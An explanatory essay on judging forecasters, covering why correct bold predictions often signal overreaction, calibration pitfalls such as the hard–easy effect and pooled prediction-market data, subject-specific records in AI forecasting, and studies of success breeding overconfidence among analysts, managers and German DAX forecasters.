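In one model, forecasters receive noisy signals about what will happen, and some overreact to them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who take all the available information into account seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare. People who overreact predict them often, so they make more of the extreme forecasts that come true and more of those that don't.

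To see how large the effect can be, suppose growth varies around its average along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and forecasters see a signal equal to growth plus noise with the same spread. On average, half of any unusual signal is noise, so a careful forecaster predicts half the signal, which is the regression formula with r equal to 0.5. An overreacting forecaster predicts the whole signal. A boom, defined as growth more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, happens in about 67 cases per 1,000.

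| Per 1,000 forecasts | Careful | Overreacting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booms predicted | 17 | 144 |
| Booms predicted correctly | 11 | 44 |
| Share of boom predictions that came true | 63% | 30% |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts four times as many booms, but has twice the average squared error. If the two types are equally common, 80% of correct boom predictions come from the worse type. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) found, as Broer and Kohlhas did, that individual professionals typically overreact to information. But Denrell and Fang's argument also depends on some of them overreacting more than others, since otherwise a correct bold forecast would not distinguish between them.

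### The experiments and the Journal's economists

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts. In the laboratory, people whose wild bets paid off were on average the worst predictors, Denrell told Harvard Business Review in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). He added that the wild predictions seemed to come from people with a particular personality, more tolerant of risk and of being nonconformist.

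The field data, Fang told Freakonomics, came from seven consecutive half-yearly surveys in which The Wall Street Journal asked about 50 economists to forecast figures such as inflation. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and the study measured how often each economist had made a similarly extreme forecast when that happened. The correlation between this measure and the economist's average error was 0.53, so those who caught more of the extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

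Sung Won Sohn was one of the few who predicted high inflation in the last period of the data, when the consensus was low, and came closest to the actual outcome. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which suggested people had money to spend. In the two preceding periods, Sohn ranked 43rd and 49th of 55.

Sohn's wider record is better than those two rankings suggest. Loyola Marymount University, where Sohn teaches, lists accuracy honours from Bloomberg News in 2001 and Blue Chip Publications in 2002. Han (2010), in The Korea Times, reported that The Wall Street Journal had just named Sohn among its top five forecasters, and the Journal did so again for forecasts of 2024. But a university profile leaves out the bad years, and an average member of a panel of 50 would make the top five about twice in 20 years by luck. Neither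 these honours nor the two poor rankings establish whether Sohn is unusually skilled.

The finance blog Daily Speculations objected that the field data cover only about three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and asked why the study did not use a longer or more recent period. The small number of separate outcomes is a bigger problem than the age of the data, because a different path for inflation could have made some of the bold economists look accurate throughout. The blog also called the measure statistically biased. That criticism has merit, because under the 20% rule a forecast that goes far beyond an extreme outcome can still count as correct while adding to the economist's average error. The field study is therefore modest evidence, though its results are consistent with the model and the experiments.

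Judging forecasters only after a crisis makes the problem worse. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters with the same information. The "ideal" forecaster made the best possible use of it, while the "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

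The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, as a calibration curve does, rather than by what happened. In the boom example, 63% of the careful forecaster's boom predictions came true, compared with 30% of the other forecaster's. Evaluating crisis years and normal years separately doesn't help, because any sorting by outcome biases the evaluation, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows.

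### When a bold hit does show skill

Denrell told Harvard Business Review that successful bold predictions do not indicate competence at all, and that even two in a row are more likely to be a fluke. This seems too strong, because in the boom example careful forecasters make only about 11% of all boom predictions but 20% of the correct ones. Being right counts in a forecaster's favour, but not enough to outweigh the boldness of the prediction, which suggests a less careful forecaster.

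How strongly success indicates skill depends on the ratio of skilled people's success rate to unskilled people's. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, give an example in which 50% of skilled people succeed and 5% of unskilled people do. If the two groups are equally large, 91% of those who succeed are skilled. Success is this informative because of the ten-to-one ratio, not the 45-point gap. For correct boom predictions the ratio was 11 to 44, so success suggested a lack of skill.

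The rest of a forecaster's record can reverse the conclusion drawn from a correct bold forecast. Someone who predicts only two booms in 100 independent forecasts, and is right both times, is almost certainly careful, because an overreacting forecaster would have predicted about 14. Two correct calls out of 14 boom predictions suggest that the forecaster overreacts. A correct bold forecast is therefore good evidence of skill when the forecaster seldom makes bold predictions and someone has counted all of them.

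In the boom example, everyone gets equally noisy signals, but a forecaster with unusually good data has less noise to discount and should make bold predictions more often. Denrell makes a similar allowance when comparing trading with the Olympic 100 metres, which no unskilled outsider will win. When luck has little influence on results, even one striking success is strong evidence of skill.

Later successes may prove less than earlier ones if success brings resources. In one of Denrell, Liu and Maslach's examples, skilled people succeed 60% of the time at first and unskilled people 40%, so a first success raises the chance that someone is skilled from 50% to 60%. That success then raises the success rate to 70% for skilled people and 59.5% for unskilled people. Because the gap is now narrower, a second success raises the chance that someone is skilled only to 64%. The same may be true of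 a forecaster whose first big success pays for a larger research staff.

Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, has a long forecasting record that includes a bold success. In November 2022, Hatzius put the chance of a US recession at 35%, when the median in a Journal survey was 65%, according to the research firm Gordon Haskett. No recession followed. Hatzius had given that outcome a 65% chance and the median forecaster 35%, so the result favours Hatzius's estimate over the median by less than two to one.

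W. P. Carey School of Business' *Goldman Sachs chief economist wins Blue Chip Forecasting Award* (2025) reports that Hatzius has also won the Blue Chip forecasting award three times, in 2009, 2011 and 2025, and is the first person to do so. If 50 equally good forecasters competed for 40 annual awards, luck alone would give about two of them at least three wins. The latest award was for the most accurate record from 2021 to 2024, and if the earlier ones also covered four years each, the 2009 and 2011 awards had two years of forecasts in common. The full set of forecasts behind the awards would be better evidence of skill than the number of awards or the recession call, because it includes the misses.

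## Why an overall hit rate misleads on hard and contested questions

A single hit rate can mislead even when it is based on a complete record of hits and misses. A forecaster who makes more errors than expected on hard calls and fewer on easy ones can look well calibrated on average.

Suppose a commentator makes 200 yes-or-no predictions, each with 90% confidence. The commentator agrees with the consensus on 180 of them, and 171 of these come true. The other 20 depart from the consensus, and 8 of these come true.

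| | Calls | Errors expected | Errors made | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the consensus | 180 | 18 | 9 | 95% |
| Departed from it | 20 | 2 | 12 | 40% |
| All calls | 200 | 20 | 21 | 89.5% |

The commentator expected 20 errors and made 21, so a calibration curve for this record would have a single point, almost exactly on the diagonal. But the commentator made six times as many errors as expected on the contrarian calls.

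Those 20 calls matter disproportionately because a contrarian call might lead a client to change plans, while a call that agrees with everyone else gives them little reason to. Because these are yes-or-no questions, the consensus was right on all 12 of the contrarian calls that failed. Copying the consensus every time would have given the commentator 183 correct answers out of 200, four more than they actually got.

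Even a forecaster without vanity can have a low hit rate on contrarian calls. If a forecaster and the consensus are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions. The forecaster is right about 99% of the time when they agree and 50% of the time when they disagree. If the consensus is right 95% of the time and the forecaster is still right 90% of the time, the forecaster is right in only 32% of disagreements. To justify 90% confidence in contrarian calls, a forecaster has to be right in nine disagreements for every one they get wrong, which is hard against a good consensus.

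Public rankings often make no allowance for this. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database that uses AI to collect and grade commentators' predictions. It ranked Tabarrok, an economist, first among individuals. The ranking uses the Wilson score, which rewards both a high hit rate and a large number of predictions. The usual version of that score is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate, which would be 84% for the commentator with 200 calls. Another 180 consensus calls, with the same 95% hit rate, would raise the score to 89% without any improvement on the contrarian calls. Tabarrok advises treating the numbers with caution, because some of what the AI counts as predictions seems to be about events already under way.

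### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists see a similar pattern when they sort quiz questions by difficulty. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, the philosopher Dorst (2023) gave about 200 US residents 20 pairs of large American cities each, such as Denver and Phoenix. For each pair, they picked the city with more people and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Dorst counted a question as hard if fewer than 75% of the answers to it were correct.

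| | Average confidence | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard questions | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| All questions | 79.8% | 68.0% |

People were about 10 points less confident on the hard questions, but their hit rate was 47 points lower. The usual explanation of the hard–easy effect is that people notice difficulty but don't adjust for it enough. Many psychologists treat the effect as important evidence that people misjudge probabilities irrationally.

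Critics think much of it comes from how researchers choose and sort their questions. Better-known cities are usually larger, but San Jose has more people than the better-known Seattle. A quiz full of pairs like this makes a sensible rule of thumb look unreliable, so some critics insist on drawing questions at random from a natural category, as Dorst did with the 20 largest cities.

Even when questions are selected at random, sorting them by their results can make people look overconfident. In the extreme case, a researcher looks only at the questions a person got wrong. The hit rate is then zero, so any confidence the person expressed will look like overconfidence. Collecting the questions that most people got wrong has a similar but milder effect. Dorst cites Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) on this point.

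Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), among others, pointed to random error in the confidence people state. Someone whose underlying beliefs are perfectly calibrated might hold 100 opinions with 70% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 90% confidence, of which 90 are right. But the confidence they state might be ten points too high half the time and ten points too low the other half.

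| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 100% | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The person now looks underconfident at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top, even though the errors had no preferred direction.

The ends of the confidence scale can produce the hard–easy effect more directly. On a two-answer question, people state confidence between 50% and 100%. If the question is so hard that the right confidence is 50%, any error raises the stated figure. If it is so easy that the right confidence is nearly 100%, errors mostly lower it.

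Random error probably isn't the whole explanation. Budescu and Wallsten, who co-wrote the 1994 paper, returned to the question with a colleague in 1997. By Dorst's account, such tests suggest that errors in reporting one's true confidence are not enough to produce the miscalibration that studies find. Random error can also do harm. In the example above, five of the 50 answers given with 100% confidence were wrong and would have misled a client who relied on them.

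The complaint about sorting by results doesn't apply to the commentator's 200 calls, because those are grouped by whether each call agreed with the consensus, which anyone could have checked before the outcome was known.

### Caplan's objection to Tetlock

The choice of questions also affects studies of experts. In December 2005 the economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib that Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* had a severe selection bias. According to the book's appendix, questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan took this to mean that Tetlock had left out questions whose answers seemed obvious to experts. If so, the book had shown that experts are overconfident only on questions where they have not reached a solid consensus.

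Adding settled questions could make experts look better. An expert with the average gap that Tetlock found, 12 percentage points, might expect 30 errors on 100 contested questions and make 42. If the expert also answers 300 settled questions with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy, the expected total rises to 33 errors and the actual total to 45. The average gap drops to three points, but the expert still makes 12 more errors than expected on the contested questions.

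Caplan concedes that experts "really do make overconfident predictions about controversial questions" and says they have to stop. For public forecasters, this concession matters more than the objection, because audiences seldom ask about things that everyone in the field already agrees on. A reader of Caplan's post compared this to American football, where people want to know whether the favourite will win by more than the bookmakers' margin, not just whether it will beat a weak team.

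The other half of Caplan's position, that experts may be well calibrated about their core findings, was a conjecture. Caplan acknowledged having a stake in it, since most of his research defends experts' beliefs against the public's. The economist Robin Hanson replied that it was a fine hypothesis and that someone should test it. Such a test would need hundreds of forecasts to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one. Many core findings, such as the case for free trade, also aren't predictions that someone can mark right or wrong on a set date. And if the hard–easy effect holds for experts, they may be underconfident on settled questions. In that case, adding these questions to the contested ones would make experts look calibrated because their underconfidence on the first cancelled out their overconfidence on the second.

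### Dorst's argument that rational people will be miscalibrated

Dorst goes further than the critics of the hard–easy effect and argues that we should expect perfectly rational people to show it. In the simplest case, a forecaster answers 100 questions, with equally good reasons for each answer, and is 75% confident in each. Half of the questions turn out to be easy, and the forecaster gets 45 of those 50 right. The other half turn out to be hard, and the forecaster gets 30 right. The total is 75, as expected, but scoring the halves separately shows 15 points of overconfidence on the hard questions and 15 points of underconfidence on the easy ones. A forecaster who can't tell hard questions from easy ones in advance has no way to avoid this.

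The full argument starts by separating how confident people are, how often they are right, and how confident their evidence entitles them to be. Researchers measure confidence and hit rates, and then often conclude that people were more confident than they should have been. Dorst asks when that conclusion follows. (Dorst reserves "overconfident" for people who are surer than their evidence warrants, and calls those whose confidence merely exceeds their hit rate "over-calibrated".)

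An overall hit rate is sometimes good evidence of skill. Dorst imagines a collection of old, biased coins with markings that reveal each coin's bias to anyone who can read them. Bianca says she can. We show her the markings on a random selection of coins, and for each one she guesses how a past toss landed and states her confidence. If about 80% of the guesses she makes with 80% confidence are right, that is good evidence that she can read the markings, even if we can't.

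This works because the example meets two conditions. The first, which Dorst calls Deference, is that if we knew how confident the evidence entitled her to be, we would be that confident too. The second, Independence, is that once we know this, we learn nothing about the rest of her guesses from how some of them turned out. When both conditions hold for an ordinary person taking a quiz, a hit rate below their confidence is evidence that the confidence is irrational. Dorst gives the example of someone with 50 opinions, each held at 80% confidence. An observer starts out thinking that the average confidence the evidence justifies in those opinions is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. That gives a 37.5% chance that it is below 75%, in which case Dorst counts the person as substantially overconfident. If only 70% of the opinions turn out to be true, that chance rises to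 78%.

Either condition can fail. Someone who gives each toss of a coin a 60% chance of heads, because the coin is biased that way, may see only 30 heads in 100 tosses. The shortfall is bad luck, which the person couldn't have known about when making the forecast. Or suppose an urn holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones, and you will draw one coin and toss it ten times. The right probability of heads is 60% for every toss, but you will get either ten heads or none, so you are certain to be miscalibrated.

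Dorst's main point is that researchers nearly always know how many answers on the whole test were right, which the participants didn't know. This overall hit rate is weak evidence of whether people's confidence was reasonable. On a two-answer question, someone who is too sure usually still picks the same answer as a more careful person, and so gets the same number right. But a low hit rate does show that the test was harder than anyone had reason to expect, and even a rational person will get fewer answers right than they expected on such a test. If the observer in the example learns that the test was hard enough to lower a rational person's score by ten points, the same result of 70% is evidence against substantial overconfidence, and the chance of it falls from 37.5% to 22%.

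Dorst simulated this with a version of Bianca who knows each coin's exact bias. The biases ranged from 50% to 100%, and Dorst grouped sets of tosses by her hit rate. In sets where she got 75% right, her average confidence was also 75%. It was 77% in sets where she got 90% right, and 72.7% in sets where she got 60% right. She can do badly on a set because it contains more uncertain coins than usual, which she can see, or because of bad luck, which she can't foresee. Her confidence therefore varies far less than her hit rate, and she shows the hard–easy effect even though she judges every coin correctly.

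The people in the city study did worse than this ideal Bianca, with a hit rate that rose less steeply as their confidence increased. Dorst got a much closer match by adding random errors to her readings, but the errors needed a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. People with errors that large might be rational on average but far off on any particular question. Even with these errors, the simulation seldom produced questions as hard as the real ones. Only 183 of eight million simulated sets had a hit rate of 51.5% or less, while the hit rate on the real hard questions was 45.2%.

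Dorst then allowed for people whose evidence about a subject is consistently misleading, such as someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook. This model fitted the data well, with random errors half as large. But Dorst thought of applying it only after seeing the data, and says readers should treat the comparison with considerable caution.

If two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, the confidence that is reasonable for the forecaster may not be reasonable for the observer, and Deference may fail from the start. Dorst leaves open whether we could then learn anything about rationality from calibration studies.

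### What the argument excuses

Dorst's argument implies that a bad result on a group of questions someone picked out afterwards doesn't show that the forecaster was vain or careless. A low hit rate in an unusually surprising year may not show it either.

This defence may even apply to some of the poor results on 90% intervals. Giving such an interval amounts to claiming with 95% confidence that the true value is above the bottom of the range, and with 95% confidence that it is below the top. In Dorst's simulations, on hard tests, no more than about 75% of the claims that people make with 95% confidence should be true. Each of the two claims would then be false at least about 25% of the time, and since they can't both be false at once, the interval would miss at least about half the time. The experts in McKenzie and colleagues' study missed slightly more than half the time. The defence is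 reasonable for someone taking one unexpectedly hard test, but less convincing for a professional who has been missing half the time for years and could have found that out.

The commentator with the 200 calls has a weaker excuse than the forecaster who gave 75% to every answer. The forecaster had no way to tell hard questions from easy ones, but the commentator could see whether informed people disagreed. Disagreement among them is a sign that a question is hard, and disagreeing with nearly all of them is a sign that the commentator may be wrong. Saying 90% whether or not they disagree ignores that information. A commentator with better data than everyone else could justify it, but a hit rate of 40% makes better data unlikely.

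Bad luck is a possible defence only if the contrarian calls depended on one another. If all 20 were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of 12 or more misses would be less than one in ten million. But if most of them followed from one unusual view of the economy, they amount to only a few separate tests, and the commentator may have been wrong about one big thing. That is less serious than being wrong about 12 separate things, but it is still a reason not to say 90% on every question that view affects.

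Being rational also doesn't make a forecast more reliable for the person using it. Clients who acted on the contrarian calls lost just as much whether the commentator's confidence was unreasonable or just unlucky. Dorst agrees that calibration scores are "a great guide to how wrong your past judgments were" and so help people to do better. Rationality also stops being an excuse once the 20 results are in, because the commentator then knows how contrarian calls have gone and should not keep giving them 90% confidence without a good reason.

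### One million forecasts, sorted by subject

Crowds can have the same problem as individuals. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. *The knowability of the future* (PNAS, 2026), by Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University, tested 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subject areas and periods from a few hours to several years.

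Overall, the forecasts were very well calibrated. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, and this broad pattern held on all the platforms and in many of the subject areas, according to the published abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). A finer analysis, however, found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. The platforms overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of election-related events, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

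Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when researchers pool the data. Suppose 1,000 contracts about conflict and 1,000 about elections all trade at 30%, and 240 of the conflict events and 360 of the election events happen. The total is 600 out of 2,000, or exactly 30%, so the pooled calibration is perfect. But someone planning for a war or an election would have been better off knowing the separate rates, 24% and 36%.

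The good overall result is still impressive. NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when much of the relevant information was not yet available. Accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, an ability called resolution. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a poor standard because forecasts with no resolution can meet it. That is a fair warning, but the differences between subjects are still useful to know about.

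*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket depends on the subject, the time left and the size of the trades. Its most stable result was that political prices are often too close to 50%, so favourites in politics win more often than their prices imply and long shots win less often. This doesn't obviously match the finding that the platforms underestimate election events, since it means they overestimate long shots. The two studies may have used different mixes of contracts. Both are still reasons not to apply a platform's overall calibration to one kind of question.

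Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, reports that Polymarket and Kalshi had gained a near-infallible reputation by correctly forecasting every state in the 2024 presidential election. In August 2026 both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and David Crowley won. We should expect about one such miss in every 20 forecasts made at 95%, so this miss alone doesn't show that the 95% figure was wrong. But the markets' reputation already rested on weak evidence. Most of the 50 states were never in serious doubt, so forecasting them correctly was little evidence of how well the markets would do in a contested primary.

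### Good records in one subject and forecasts in another

An overall hit rate depends on the mix of questions, and that mix can change. If the commentator made half of the next 200 calls against the consensus, with the same hit rate as before on each type of call, errors would rise from 21 to 65 even though the commentator's judgment was no worse. The old overall hit rate would be a very poor guide to the new one.

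Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that something like this is happening to people with good records of forecasting artificial intelligence. ("Alpha" is a finance term for an advantage over the market.) They earned their reputations mostly on technical questions, where they could do well by extending trends that looked like straight lines on a logarithmic graph and believing the results, even when these sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks the course of AI will increasingly depend on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture, which often have no such trend to extend.

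The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. By Nardo's count, the technical forecasts held up well. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to work as agents. The essay also put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Kokotajlo expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological systems, and a shift in people's political views caused by AI. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged being wrong about the scale of the propaganda and probably wrong about the persuasion.

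*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, shows a similar difference. Nardo judges its technical forecasts to be roughly on track. But in the scenario, China brings its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, while in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers a few forecasts from one person and his collaborators, and sorting forecasts by subject after learning the results can easily make the difference look clearer than it was. For instance, Nardo counts the forecast that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would shape what they said as a mostly technical success, but it could just as well be cultural. The essay also told a single story without giving a probability for each claim, so the misses show a lower hit rate on politics and culture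 but not how overconfident Kokotajlo was about them.

Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* was less precise than the earlier essay, although a team spent months on it and it looked only about two years ahead instead of five. It gave wide date ranges and left open whether the laboratories would coordinate. Nardo attributes this to the forecasters having moved into subjects that are harder to predict. That may well be right, but we should also hope for wider ranges from forecasters who know that their record was built on easier questions.

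## What success does to a forecaster's confidence

A forecaster who keeps being right has some reason to become more confident, because correct forecasts are evidence of skill. But confidence can rise by more than the record justifies. A common explanation is *self-attribution bias*, the tendency to credit successes to one's own skill and blame failures on luck or circumstances. With this bias, a success raises confidence more than an equally informative failure lowers it, so even a forecaster with a mediocre record can end up feeling talented.

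### A model of learning from hits and misses

In *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001), the economists Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean modelled a trader who has to work out from results whether his or her ability is high or low. An unbiased trader would update the probability of each using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The trader in the model makes one mistake, multiplying the weight of every correct prediction, as evidence of high ability, by a factor γ (gamma) greater than one.

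The same model works for a forecaster. Suppose high-ability forecasters are right 70% of the time and low-ability ones 50%, and a new forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. A hit is 1.4 times as likely from a high-ability forecaster (0.7/0.5), so each hit multiplies the odds of high ability by 1.4. Each miss multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). After five hits and five misses, the odds are

1.4⁵ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.42

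which is a 29% chance of high ability. If γ is 1.2, each hit multiplies the odds by 1.68 instead, and the result is

1.68⁵ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 1.04

or a 51% chance. Being wrong half the time should have lowered this forecaster's opinion of his or her own ability, but raised it slightly. The forecaster now expects about 60 hits in the next 100 forecasts, when the evidence supports about 56.

The effect of more experience depends on the size of the bias. The table shows how likely forecasters think they are to have high ability if they are right exactly half the time.

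| Forecasts made | No bias (γ = 1) | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 29% | 40% | 51% |
| 30 | 7% | 23% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2% | 60% |

With γ at 1.1, the gap between the biased and unbiased beliefs grows from 11 points after ten forecasts to about 17 after 30, then shrinks to 2 after 100. Gervais and Odean predicted this pattern. As Deaves and colleagues describe it, successful people may be more overconfident than newcomers for a time, but they should eventually learn from experience how good they are.

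One hit and one miss together multiply a forecaster's estimated odds of having talent by 0.84γ, which is more than one whenever γ is above about 1.19. With γ at 1.2, a forecaster who is right only half the time will therefore grow steadily surer of having talent with experience.

People can overweight their hits without being vain. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Jin and Odean, 2021) reports an experiment in which investors judged their ability by the gains and losses they had realized by selling, rather than by their whole portfolio. Investors also tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which is called the disposition effect. Suppose five of an investor's ten shares have risen and five have fallen, and the investor has sold four of the winners and one of the losers. The four hits in five sales imply a 70% chance of high ability, while the whole portfolio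 implies 29%. An investor who counts only the sales would therefore be overconfident even after applying Bayes' rule correctly. Remembering hits better than misses would have the same effect on a forecaster.

### Analysts and managers after four good quarters

Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, studied analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Those who had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus in their next forecast. Hilary and Menzly call the effect economically meaningful and think short-lived success had made these analysts overconfident in their ability.

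Regression toward the mean could produce both results. A consensus forecast is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, so an analyst who has had four accurate quarters has probably also been close to the consensus, partly by chance. In the fifth quarter, the analyst's accuracy and distance from the consensus should return to normal. Overconfidence should make the analyst less accurate, and move them further from the consensus, than is normal for that analyst. The findings held up under different estimation methods and control variables, but that alone doesn't rule out regression toward the mean.

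Analysts may also feel freer to disagree with the consensus after a good year, because a wrong forecast does less damage to an established reputation than to a newcomer's. They might then publish bolder forecasts without being any more confident in them, and would lose accuracy if the consensus was usually better. Neither accuracy nor boldness measures confidence directly, so this explanation is hard to rule out for analysts.

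In *Endogenous overconfidence in managerial forecasts*, Hilary and Hsu (2011) examined managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings. After four quarters of accurate forecasts, managers' next forecasts were less accurate and further from the analysts' consensus. They were also more precise, which is closer to a measure of confidence. Regression to the mean could explain the drop in accuracy, but it gives no obvious reason for managers to become more precise.

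The study covered 5,768 forecasts issued between 1994 and 2007, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. When the streak of accurate forecasts was longer by one standard deviation, the next forecast's error was larger by 14% of the median error. If the median error were ten cents a share, the increase would be a noticeable but modest 1.4 cents.

Investors and analysts seem to have anticipated this. For each extra standard deviation of streak, the three-day share price response to a revised forecast was weaker by about 40% of the median response, and the analysts' own response was weaker by more than 50% of its median. If a run of success had given managers the extra credibility to make bold forecasts, the responses should have been stronger. This counts against the idea that a safe reputation explains their boldness, unless managers thought their reputations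 were safer than they were.

Hilary and Hsu conclude that managers on a streak do worse than their own skill and circumstances would predict, not that they do worse than other managers. Someone choosing between two managers might therefore still be right to trust the one with the better record. Hilary and Hsu also found that the overconfidence was temporary, because poor results led managers to lower their opinion of their own skill.

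### German professionals and the DAX

Deaves and colleagues measured confidence using forecasters' intervals, which are a more direct measure than boldness. The ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, surveys about 350 financial professionals every month, most of them at banks, insurers and large companies. In February 2003 it began asking them to forecast the DAX, an index of 30 large German companies, six months ahead and to give a 90% interval around their best guess.

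Just over two years of data contain only four separate six-month periods, so the researchers converted each answer into a one-month interval. They assumed the forecaster expected steady growth and divided the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by √6, because uncertainty about a share index grows roughly with the square root of time. A range of 490 points either side of the six-month forecast became 200 points either side of the one-month forecast. In the best months about 80% of these intervals contained the actual index, but often fewer than half did.

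The researchers then asked how a hit or a miss changed the width of the forecaster's next interval. They divided each width by the average width for that month, to allow for changes that affected everyone. From 4,966 observations they estimated

change in relative width = 0.046 − 0.090 × H

where H is 1 after a hit and 0 after a miss. So forecasters widened their intervals by 4.6% of the average width after a miss and narrowed them by 4.4% after a hit.

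The narrowing after success fits the idea that success breeds confidence. But Deaves and colleagues admit that the nearly equal effects of success and failure do not fit self-attribution bias, under which success should count for more. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) cites the 2010 version of the study as casting doubt on that bias.

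The doubt is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured each interval's width relative to that month's average. The average relative width is therefore always one, so if some forecasters' relative widths rise, others' must fall. Suppose all the intervals are 100 points wide and half of them hit. The forecasters who hit narrow their next intervals to 92 points, while the others widen theirs to only 101. Success has changed confidence eight times as much as failure has. But the average width is now 96.5 points, so the first group's relative width has fallen by 4.7% and the second's has risen by the same amount. When about half of the intervals hit, this measure will show roughly equal changes whether or not forecasters are biased.

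There is also reason to doubt that the forecasters were reacting to their results at all. A person who ignored every result could show the same pattern. If each of this person's intervals were either 80 or 120 points wide, with equal probability, and the wide ones hit 60% of the time and the narrow ones 40%, the intervals that hit would average 104 points and those that missed would average 96. The next interval would average 100 in both cases, so the intervals would narrow by an average of four points after a hit and widen by four after a miss, which are almost exactly the changes that Deaves and colleagues found.

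Hits and misses explained very little, as the equation accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in width changes (adjusted R² = 0.004). The forecasters had never stated the one-month intervals and may never have checked them, which would hide part of any real effect. Still, width changes were lower after a hit than after a miss in all but one of the months that the researchers analyzed separately.

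### What experience did to the German forecasters

The survey's respondents had worked in financial markets for between one and 45 years, with an average of 15. Among 239 forecasters, hit rates were about 1.2 percentage points lower for every three additional years of experience. Someone with 20 more years of experience than a colleague would therefore have a hit rate about eight points lower.

If successful people learn to be overconfident, experienced forecasters should give narrower intervals, but their intervals were not reliably narrower (p = 0.28). Their forecasts were less accurate, and that was the only part of the explanation that the data supported. Deaves and colleagues speculate that people put in less effort as they get older. In the US survey that Campbell and Moore studied, by contrast, more experienced economists were more accurate and more confident. Comparing different people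 at one time also can't show how anyone changed over a career.

The 2005 abstract makes stronger claims than these tables support. It says that successful forecasters become more overconfident "in conformity to" Gervais and Odean's model, and that experienced ones have "learned to be overconfident". The first claim leaves out that forecasters responded just as strongly to failure. The second suggests that forecasters grow more certain with experience, but the experienced forecasters in the sample stood out for being less accurate.

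The abstract also states that markets become more overconfident when returns have been high. This claim is based on about two years of monthly averages. Forecasters became more confident, giving narrower intervals on average, after a month in which the DAX had risen (p = 0.028), but the share of them who had just been right made no difference. The narrower intervals may have been partly justified, since rising markets are often calmer.

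Deaves and colleagues are more careful in the abstract of the 2010 journal version. They describe "some degree of rational learning", because forecasters widen their intervals after failure as much as they narrow them after success. They attribute the effect of experience mainly to "knowledge deterioration" and drop the claim about markets. This abstract summarizes the evidence better, although equal responses to success and failure are not really a sign of rational learning, for a reason explained below.

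### Finance chiefs who forecast again a year later

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a newer and larger study that doesn't use relative widths, examined 14,800 forecasts of the US stock market's return over the next year by companies' chief financial officers (CFOs). Each CFO gave a best guess and an 80% interval. The best guesses were right on average, at 5.0% a year, but only 31.5% of the intervals contained the actual return. The average interval was 14.3 percentage points wide, while an 80% interval based on the market's history since 1950 would be about 40.6 points wide.

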